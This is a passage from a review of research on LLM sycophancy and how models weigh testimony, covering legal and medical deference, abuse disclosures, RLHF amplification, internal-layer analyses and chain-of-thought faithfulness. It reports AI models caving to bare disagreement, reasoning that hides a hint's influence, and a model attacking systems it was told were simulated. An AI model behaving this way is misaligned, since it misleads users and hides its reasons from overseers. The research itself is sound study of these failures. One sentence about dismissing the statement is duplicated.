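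The models' response to the size of the earlier score is more worrying. An earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than one of 3.9 does. But on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave each possible score almost the same probability whether it had seen a 1.0 or a 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The first result looks like a reaction to being told that the text had failed, and only the second resembles anchoring. Other lines added to the prompt may also have contributed. Telling the model that the creative piece was a revision, without giving an earlier score, lowered the piece's average score from 5.00 to 4.80.

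Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested real decisions. A company had used a model to sort 441 marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and people had then labelled them correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the first model's errors when it was shown no earlier label and 11.3 percent when it was shown the wrong label. On the messages that the first model had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

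Every label in this test was wrong, so GPT-4.1 could not benefit from correct ones. The first model had been right about half the time on a task with three possible answers, so its full set of labels would have given some information. A fair test of whether to show the labels would include both right and wrong ones, as they occur in practice.

A warning to disregard earlier evaluations removed the loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but did not improve the scores on the one summary where the researchers tried it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop on that summary from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

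### Lawyers, clients and plain disagreement

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* suggests that simple disagreement can sway a model's legal judgment even when the model resists claimed credentials. It covers 6,305 exchanges on 180 mainly American legal questions, in which models faced pressure that had no legal support. Models abandoned correct answers in 62.1 percent of cases. The model that best resisted people claiming to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7 percent of the questions when someone simply disagreed.

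This is backwards, because an attorney's view deserves some weight even without reasons, while a stranger's bare disagreement deserves very little. A company that tested models only against false credentials would have picked this one as the safest. Initial accuracy would not have helped it choose either, because the models all started between 60.0 and 68.9 percent but differed widely in how well they resisted pressure.

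Some legal questions have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its mind about one isn't necessarily making an error. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 appeals on which the original judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker models argue each side, and another model decides the case. The judge model is too easily persuaded if its decision depends heavily on which model argued each side, but if no argument can change its decision, it isn't considering either side's case. The same standard would suit a prompt in which a user writes "my lawyer says we'll win", where the model should be open to changing its estimate because of the lawyer's reasons but not the lawyer's eloquence.

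Clients also bring their own theories of the case. For *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients from 461 Chinese and American court cases. The clients described events as they believed them, and on average the parties disputed 69 percent of the facts. Each of 26 models interviewed the clients for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of them, picked up 84 percent of the facts but handled only 58 percent correctly in the memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the facts and made nothing up, but it built its memo on the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or policy promised the bonus.

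Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy. It could also be weak legal reasoning, because no client presented the same facts without a theory, so the theory's effect can't be measured. Clients who challenged the model harmed its work less than clients who deferred to it or said little.

### "My employer says it's legal"

Workers and tenants often ask language models about something that a boss, landlord or friend has told them is legal. No published experiment appears to have compared a model's answers with and without that assurance while keeping the facts fixed, so its effect on the model's legal advice is unknown.

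The closest evidence concerns the user's own wishes. According to Stanford University (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that models often affirmed users' choices even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. But a model can affirm a choice without calling it lawful. An employee who repeats the boss's assurance may also hope to hear that the boss is wrong, and sycophancy would then push the model to reject the assurance.

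Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a case in which that seems to have happened. A woman settled a disability claim in January 2024, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally means the claimant can't bring it again. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it. He refused, and when she consulted ChatGPT about the refusal, it sided with her. The lawyer knew the file and his view fitted the dismissal, so his opinion deserved more weight. One anecdote can't show how often this happens.

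An employer's assurance deserves much less weight, because the employer profits from it and would probably give it whether or not it was true. An employer's admission of underpaying someone is far more informative, since few would falsely admit to that. Legal assurances are easier to check than medical ones because somebody can look up the rule. A model can't examine a patient's calf, but it can ask which exemption the employer has in mind and check whether it covers the job.

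Looking up the rule helps a model only if the text is genuine. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 1,127 four-option questions about how European Union laws affect one another. The models answered from memory, then with the real documents, then with documents altered to point to a wrong answer. The prompt allowed them to discount anything that looked misleading. The last column gives results for the same kind of alteration on medical exam questions.

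| Model | Law, from memory | Law, real documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so the altered documents steered the two larger models to wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues call this excessive trust in authority and describe it as a weakness of models more in law than in medicine. "Excessive" is a little harsh, because a reader with no other source has good reason to believe a document that gives a false date for a repeal, although some models had given the right answer from memory. The contrast with medicine comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models, and four of the seven models did worse with the altered medical texts than with the legal ones.

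### "Everyone does it" and "somebody checked"

There seem to be no paired-prompt experiments on everyday hazards such as spoiled food, cleaning chemicals, gas and driving while tired. MedPRESS comes close, since a third of its dialogues concern self-care at home. Vaid's agents copied one another's cheating, but that experiment tested their conduct, not how they judged danger.

Take a user who smells gas in the kitchen, and suppose that such a smell means a leak 30 percent of the time. The neighbours say that the whole building smells like that, which they would say in 80 percent of leaks and 90 percent of harmless cases. Or the user watched an engineer test the pipes, with a method that misses 5 percent of leaks and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases. Or the landlord says that somebody tested the pipes and found nothing. Half of all landlords report a real test, and the other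 half say this regardless. (All these figures are invented.)

| Assurance | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30.0% |
| "The whole building smells like that" | 0.89 | 27.6% |
| "The landlord says it was tested" | 0.54 | 18.8% |
| The user watched a clear test | 0.05 | 2.2% |

A real check is much better evidence than a habit, but it loses most of its value when nobody knows whether it took place. A good reply to the tenant would ask who did the test, when they did it, and whether the smell began afterwards.

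Even if the best assurance in the table greatly lowers the model's estimate of the risk, the model might still be right to tell the user to go outside and call the gas emergency line. Doing so takes an hour, while ignoring a leak can kill. If a needed call does 99 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, calling is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is above 1 percent, as it is in all four rows.

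"Everyone does it" is some evidence of safety if people have done it often and somebody would have noticed any harm. When nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent attempts, the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well is about 3/*n* per attempt. At that risk, a clean record would occur only about 5 percent of the time. If ten colleagues have each driven home thirty times after a double shift without a crash, the risk is probably below 1 percent per drive. But it could still be close to 1 percent, which would be appalling. A colleague who did crash may also have left the company, so "everyone" wouldn't include them.

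### Violence described as nothing

Researchers have begun to test how chatbots respond to people who mention violence at home, though usually without a reassurance in the prompt. The exception is a very small study, *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026). Egal and Taskin sent five invented disclosures by children to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one disclosure, the child reports violence and then takes it back. Three chatbots still treated the report as important, and three accepted that it was nothing.

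The retraction should have counted for little. Children take back true reports as well as false ones, and a child who is afraid of an adult has an obvious reason to take back a true one. The first message also describes an event, while "it's nothing" is only an opinion about it.

The test used one conversation per chatbot and had no version without the retraction, so it can't show that the retraction changed anything. The three chatbots that accepted it might have failed to address the violence anyway. In two of the other disclosures, the child hinted at distress or mentioned being hurt while asking for help with homework, and no chatbot responded adequately. All six recognized the harm when the child said that somebody was abusing a friend and asked how to keep it secret. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that trained interviewers ask children.

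Developers may not be looking for this failure. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories in 17 sets of safety rules and benchmarks, of which 144 were defined clearly enough to classify. Most covered what a model must not write, and none covered a user who reveals that another person is hurting them.

Adults often mention abuse in passing too, among ordinary requests. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five warning signs. The user mentioned the signs either all together in the 21st message or one by one during a conversation about things like recipes and replies to friends. Three mental health support workers decided what a good reply would be.

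| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26 to 59% | 3 to 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68 to 97% | 59 to 87% |

The facts were the same in both versions, so none of the drop is justified. Spreading the signs out may work like minimization, because each sign looks minor beside a question about pasta. Or the models may have lost track of earlier messages. Professionals make a similar mistake. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides, in which practitioners in six reviews said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier assessments together.

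The language of the prompt also matters. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) tested seven chatbots with a message, written in nine languages, from a woman whose partner tracks her phone and who has stopped arguing about it. The researchers scored 3,528 replies on whether the chatbot recognized the partner's control and whether it wrote the letter that would help her give in. How well the chatbots protected her differed sharply between languages, and the differences did not follow the amount of training text in each language.

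None of the prompts in these studies includes an assurance that a frightened partner might well pass on, such as "he says he'd never actually do it". The person who made the threat has reason to say this whether or not he means to carry it out, so it should barely lower a model's estimate of the danger.

### When a model is told that nothing is real

When a model acts on computer systems by itself, a false assurance can lead it to cause harm directly. For example, a company might test whether a model can break into computer networks and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated, when a configuration error has connected it to the internet and one of its targets belongs to a real business.

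The assurance here comes from the operator, who sets up the test and gives the model its instructions. An operator is in a much better position than a bystander to know what is real, so the model is right to believe the assurance at first, but it would be wrong to keep believing it regardless of the evidence. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that such assurances are true 99 times in 100, and the model then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real rise from 1/99 to 50/99, a probability of about one in three. That is far too high to go on attacking, particularly if the model can stop and ask.

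Telling the model the truth might not prevent the harm. The model could dismiss the statement as part of the exercise, or accept it as true and attack anyway.

The model may have disbelieved the statement and taken it for part of the exercise, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. It probably understood the danger, because it often said that attacking would be harmful when the institute asked it separately. A test made up only of risk assessment questions would have overrated the model's safety.

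## How an opinion changes the answer inside the model

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. In *preference training*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

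The early evidence for this comes from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. They found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference affects the finished model. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another,

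odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap),

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With β and the gap both at 1, a model that agreed with a false belief 20 percent of the time would agree about 40 percent of the time. One that agreed 0.1 percent of the time would reach only 0.27 percent. Preference training therefore amplifies agreement that already occurs and has little effect where the base model is sure of its answer.

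Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user had hinted at a wrong answer and used reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them for each question. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

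Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. A rater who also thinks puffy legs after a flight are harmless will mark down an answer that recommends seeing a doctor. This explanation covers beliefs the user holds or hints at. It would apply to "my sister says it's nothing" only if the remark suggests what the user believes, or if raters dislike seeing a relative contradicted, which nobody seems to have tested.

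### What base models already do

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether preference training is the only reason opinions sway models. If it were, base models would ignore opinions. The researchers used 13 versions of open models from five lineages, saved at different stages of training. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the model's *lead*, the log odds of its own answer against a wrong one, and the *push*, how much an opinion favoring the wrong answer reduced that lead. The model can switch to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

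Suppose an opinion has a push of 2. A base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer, while a chat model with a lead of 5 keeps it, even though the opinion pushes both equally. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so chat models changed fewer answers when the opinion came with the question, even though it pushed them no less.

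The base models also ranked speakers much as the finished models did, for example placing a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. Base and finished models ranked the same speaker higher in 196 of 200 such comparisons, ten for each lineage and dataset. However, much of an opinion's effect did not depend on the speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. An experiment whose control prompt has no added sentence will therefore count some of this effect as deference.

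Yielding to an objection in conversation, by contrast, comes mostly from later training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their right answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the right answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had given with the highest confidence. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem, but in OLMo 2 each stage made it worse.

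Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about opinions given with the question. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and wrongly labelled examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to the cued wrong one 11 times, while the chat version did so about 5,950 times. Three of the other four base models also rarely switched, but the base version of Qwen2.5 switched more than its chat version.

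Yao and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference in measurement: Gupta's team counted changed answers, while their own team measured how strongly the opinion pushed the model. That can't be the full explanation, because in Yao's own tests the chat models changed fewer answers than the base models when the opinion came with the question. The two studies also used different prompts and cues. Of Gupta's cues, only an explicit suggestion left a clear trace inside the base models, which supports the view that a model learns to register an opinion in pretraining and that later training changes how it responds. Gupta and colleagues followed only one lineage, OLMo 2, stage by stage. Its rate of switching answers rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

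### Reading the answer layer by layer

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A final output step turns the last layer's numbers into an answer. Researchers use a technique called the *logit lens* to apply that step to an earlier layer's numbers and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

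*When Truth Is Overridden* used this technique on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after testing the answers of seven small models. When the prompt included "I believe the right answer is..." with a wrong option, the seven models chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average. For the readings, the researchers scored each option *x* at each layer as

score(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − lowest *l*) / (highest *l* − lowest *l*),

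where *l* is the raw output value for an option. The leading option always scores 1 and the last always scores 0.

In Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's answer led clearly in layers 1 to 10. Prompts with and without an opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, with the right answer pulling ahead when there was no opinion and the user's answer pulling ahead when there was one. The opinion didn't quite override the right answer, because the right answer had never built up a strong lead. In Qwen2.5, the turning point came at about layer 22 of 28. The leading option gets a score of 1 however small its lead, so the scores show where the order of the options changed but not the size of the lead.

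To test cause and effect, the researchers copied a layer's numbers from a run without the opinion into a run with it. Llama's agreement with the user fell by 36 percent. Copying in the other direction raised its agreement to 47 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which comes close to replacing the answer itself. A swap around layer 19 would have been a better test of whether the opinion takes effect there.

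### Whose opinion the layers register

*When Truth Is Overridden* concludes that claimed expertise has little effect because models don't represent it internally. Prompts from self-described beginners, intermediates and experts produced nearly identical patterns in Llama's last layer, while prompts with an opinion but no self-description produced a very different one. Since all of these prompts contained an opinion, the difference shows that the self-description affected the model's internal state, but it does little to explain why opinions change the answer.

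The published results also contradict the conclusion when the speaker is someone other than the user. The table shows the share of answers that matched the speaker's wrong opinion.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
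| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Every model agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", by an average of about 16 percentage points across all three levels of expertise. With "they believe", the four models trained to follow instructions agreed more with experts than with beginners, by 6 to 11 points. So these models discount only users' claims about their own expertise, which is sensible when anyone can claim to be an expert. In Llama, the internal patterns for third-person beginners and experts were also very similar, but its answers to them differed by 11 points, so similar patterns are poor evidence that a model ignores a difference.

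*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* found a strong effect of medical rank and gives two more reasons for the conflict. It used recognised titles, such as board-certified physician, instead of descriptions of competence, and it matched the speaker's field to the question.

It also placed the opinion after the question, while *When Truth Is Overridden* placed it before. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end made all five tested models follow it more, by up to 9.9 percentage points. In the ChatGPT Health test, the relative's remark came before the symptoms, so it might have had a larger effect at the end of the message.

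### Whether the right answer survives

*A Mechanistic View* extends the layer readings to Gemma 2 9B and the newer Qwen3 8B, and also covers Llama 3.1 8B. A physician's wrong suggestion overtook the right answer at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen3. The researchers also used prompts without a suggestion to train *probes*, small programs that predict the right answer from a layer's numbers. On the questions where the suggestion had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

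The researchers call this knowledge erasure, but the probes can't establish that the knowledge is gone. The probes were trained on questions that the model mostly answered correctly, so the right answer and the answer the model was about to give were usually the same letter. A probe that had only learned to read the coming answer would fail in the same way once that answer changed. The knowledge could also persist in another form, or in the numbers for earlier parts of the text.

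Gupta and colleagues provide evidence that some knowledge of the right answer persists. They calculated the average difference between the internal states of models that had followed a cue and those that had resisted it, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model was answering. This restored the right answer in 7 to 20 percent of the cases where a chat model had switched, compared with under 5 percent for a random change of the same size. At least 90 percent of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. In the cases where the right answer wasn't restored, the knowledge may have been erased, or the method may be too crude to recover it.

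All of these readings require access to a model's internal numbers, and they come from small open models, the newest of which is Qwen3 8B. A current commercial chatbot may not handle a relative's remark in the same way.

### Shifts that the final answer hides

Output probabilities can reveal shifts that leave the most likely answer unchanged, and measuring them requires no reading of layers.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured such shifts in response to arbitrary numbers. Six older models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, answered questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability, of every answer from 0% to 100%, scaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and used them as weights to average the answers. The anchoring effect is the difference between the average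 after a high number and the average after a low one.

A second measure assigns part of the effect to the anchor. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination *S* and each answer, the method takes the log-probability with the anchor and subtracts the log-probability without it. The anchor's contribution is the average,

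contribution = (1/8) Σ [log P(answer | *S* with anchor) − log P(answer | *S*)].

This is a *Banzhaf value*, a measure first devised for voting power. Unlike Shapley values, the Banzhaf values of the four parts needn't add up to the whole effect, so they aren't strictly shares of it. The last column below shows how many times larger the anchor's contribution to an answer's probability was when the anchor was 65 than when it was 10, averaged over the 101 answers on the logarithmic scale.

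| Model and question | Estimate after 10 | Estimate after 65 | Ratio of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, South American countries in the UN | 23.4% | 52.1% | 11.54 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, Asian countries | 46.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 |
| Phi-2, English-speaking countries | 21.3% | 23.5% | 3.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, English-speaking countries | 67.4% | 61.5% | 2.22 |

Both measures moved in the same direction for Gemma, but GPT-Neo's estimate rose while the anchor's contribution fell, and Llama's estimate fell while the anchor's contribution rose. The two measures can move in opposite directions because an estimate depends on how likely the answers are relative to one another, while the average contribution depends on whether the anchor makes all of them more or less likely.

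Suppose the only possible answers are 20% and 60%, and they start equally likely, so the estimate is 40%. If a higher anchor cuts the probability of "20%" to a quarter of its original value and leaves the probability of "60%" unchanged, the estimate rises to 52%, but the average log-probability falls. If the anchor instead doubles the probability of both answers, the average log-probability rises and the estimate stays at 40%. The contribution also averages over incomplete prompts, including ones with no question, which no user would send.

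The change in the estimate is therefore the better guide to whether a remark has shifted a judgment. A similar analysis of a triage prompt could separate the symptoms, the speaker and the verdict, but its results would need the same caution.

### Whether the explanation mentions the opinion

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but it may not show the sister's influence. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer changed what models chose, but the reasoning often did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models exam questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

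Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. In one hint, a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a wrong answer was correct. Young counted a model as influenced if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times across the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt; a sixth kind only reordered the options. The models disclosed the influence in 69.7 percent of these cases. For the professor's opinion the rate was 53.9 percent, and for Qwen3.5 27B it was 24.2 percent. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints that suggested cheating, such as a stolen answer key.

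DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8 percent of the time in this study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for disclosure was looser. The standard greatly affects the measured rate. The figure of 53.9 percent comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the professor's opinion. A procedure that counted any phrase like "the professor said" as disclosure put the rate at 97.3 percent. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't make clear that the opinion had decided their answer.

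These rates may also be slightly too low. Young ran each question once with each hint, so a model that switched to the hinted answer for another reason would count as hiding the hint's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more fundamentally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, and that argument would then be a faithful account of the choice. This defence is weaker when the model would not have accepted the argument without the opinion.

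Most users read only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. Young searched both the answers and the reasoning for words connected with the hint, a rougher test than the one that produced the 69.7 percent figure.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
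| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the model was asked for one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, the user isn't told about the hint.

### What a user could detect

An answer that doesn't mention the sister is weak evidence that her remark had no effect. Suppose that such a remark changes the advice in 20 percent of cases, and that 5 percent of unchanged answers mention it (both figures are invented). If 28.6 percent of changed answers mention it, as in Young's exam questions, the lack of a mention lowers the chance of influence only from 20 to about 16 percent. A mention doesn't prove influence either, since a model can refer to the sister and then reject her view.

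The model's explanation may contain clues that an opinion changed its answer. *A Mechanistic View* gives three examples in which a physician's wrong suggestion changed the answer, and a reader could notice the influence more easily in some than in others.

Gemma 2 answered a question about the urine of a patient with ketoacidosis. It reasoned correctly, with and without the suggestion, that the bicarbonate would be low, but after the suggestion it chose an option in which bicarbonate was high. A careful reader without medical training could catch this contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

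Given the case of a newborn whose diapers smelled of caramel, Qwen3 at first correctly identified maple syrup urine disease. After the suggestion, it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, which causes a musty odour instead. The explanation was internally consistent but relied on this false claim, so a reader would have to look up the symptom to find the error.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. Llama 3.1 was asked to name the design of a study that measured prevalence, and it first used the word "prevalence" to reach the right answer, a cross-sectional study. After the suggestion, its explanation left the word out and called the study retrospective because the researchers had looked back at old records. The researchers did look back at old records, so a reader who checked that statement would find nothing wrong.

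An explanation of the swollen calf could fail in the same way. "Mild swelling is common after hours of sitting and often settles within days" is true, but it leaves out that only one leg is swollen. A user can check whether the answer covers every symptom they reported, but they may not see why the omission matters if they don't know that swelling in one leg is a warning sign.

A paired-prompt test is a better check than reading the model's explanation. The user can send the message several times with the sister's remark and several times without it, starting a new conversation each time. If the answer is always "today" without the remark and always "Monday" with it, the remark is very probably the cause.

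## Teaching models to weigh testimony

A model that weighs testimony well would adjust its estimate a lot for reliable speakers and hardly at all for unreliable ones. The easiest way to test whether models can do this is to tell them how reliable each speaker is.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and its accuracy on such questions, from 50 to 100 percent. The researchers invented this adviser and had it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". That made 36 versions of each question, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in every version.

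Bayes' rule gives the right change in confidence. If *c* is the model's confidence in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy *r* disagrees, then

confidence afterwards = *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*].

If a model is 80 percent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 63 percent and keep its answer.

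Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, but it lowered its confidence far too much when the adviser disagreed. When it couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after disagreement and 1.10 times as far after agreement. In the example, a model that moved 2.58 times as far as it should would fall to 37 percent and switch. Unless Gemma's confidence was above about 77 percent, it usually switched even when the adviser was only 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss.

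Gemma changed its answer after 39.2 percent of disagreements when it could see its first answer, compared with 85.0 percent when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to a different model. The two errors partly cancel, so a model that can see its earlier answer may look well balanced without weighing the advice properly.

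GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also gave too much weight to disagreement. All these models are now old, and they were tested on trivia. A sister's "it's nothing" does contradict a model that would otherwise answer "today", but the remark is normally in the prompt before the model answers.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a related error when they suggested answers to arithmetic problems. They describe the result as

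log odds afterwards = *w* × log odds before + effect of the suggestion,

where *w* is the weight on the model's own first judgment. Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1, but in the nine models they measured this way it was between 0.20 and 0.65. At 0.4, first odds of 9 to 1 count as only 2.4 to 1. The weight was higher when the suggestion came from a user than when it came from a software tool, so the models held on to their own judgment more firmly against people.

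### Recognizing a reliable source

A model can identify the more reliable source and still not favour its account. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of accuracy. It asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which account they supported. It then swapped the records. The last column shows how far the swap moved the models' choices towards the source that now had the better record.

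| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

If two sources differ only in their records, a model should choose the account from the source with the better record, even if the difference is small. GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is therefore right. But a choice between two accounts can't show whether a model gives a good record too much weight when it estimates a probability.

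The records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports rested on independent evidence, for example whether five friends had each looked at the leg or were all repeating one account. The same change shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, perhaps because the records had already determined them.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the models relied on. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the facts increased the effect of the records. Adding a principle for weighing sources to an organized list of the evidence increased that effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points over the list alone. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable gain. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on questions that a trusted record had settled.

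Asking a model to check a suggestion may help less. Kawada and Kellis found that models correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic problem when asked to check it, then used that answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when they had to solve the problem.

### What it costs to ignore everyone

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard other people's opinions. This would protect the user whose friend says the calf is nothing to worry about. In that invented example, the friend's reassurance lowers the chance of an emergency only from 20 to 18.2 percent, still above the 15 percent threshold for going today.

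Now suppose a father asks about a feverish three-year-old and adds, "His mother says he isn't acting normally." Based on the facts alone, the chance of a serious infection is 5 percent, and the mother is five times as likely to say this when the infection is serious. (These figures are invented too.) Her remark raises the chance to 20.8 percent, so the child should see a doctor today.

| How the model treats relatives and friends | Friend: "It's nothing" | Mother: "He isn't acting normally" |
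|---|---|---|
| Follows them | Can wait (wrong) | Today (right) |
| Ignores them | Today (right) | Can wait (wrong) |
| Weighs them | Today (right) | Today (right) |

The mother's remark needs a likelihood ratio of at least 3.4 to change the advice. The ratio for parental concern was far above that in the Belgian study and far below it in the Finnish one, so a model shouldn't change its advice whenever a parent is worried. But this mother is comparing the child with how he usually behaves, which the model can't do.

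The MedPRESS results showed that telling a model to ignore opinions doesn't work reliably. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Every prompt included both sides' accounts, and only the label showing which side was the user's changed. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the user. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's reduced the bias but didn't remove it, while telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

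Instructions to be critical can also reduce trust in good evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), models read a workplace discussion in which one source backed its estimate with either valid or impossible statistics. The researchers scored that source's influence from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources' estimates, to 1, where it matched that source's estimate. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to verify the statistics lowered the source's influence by 0.15 when they were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid.

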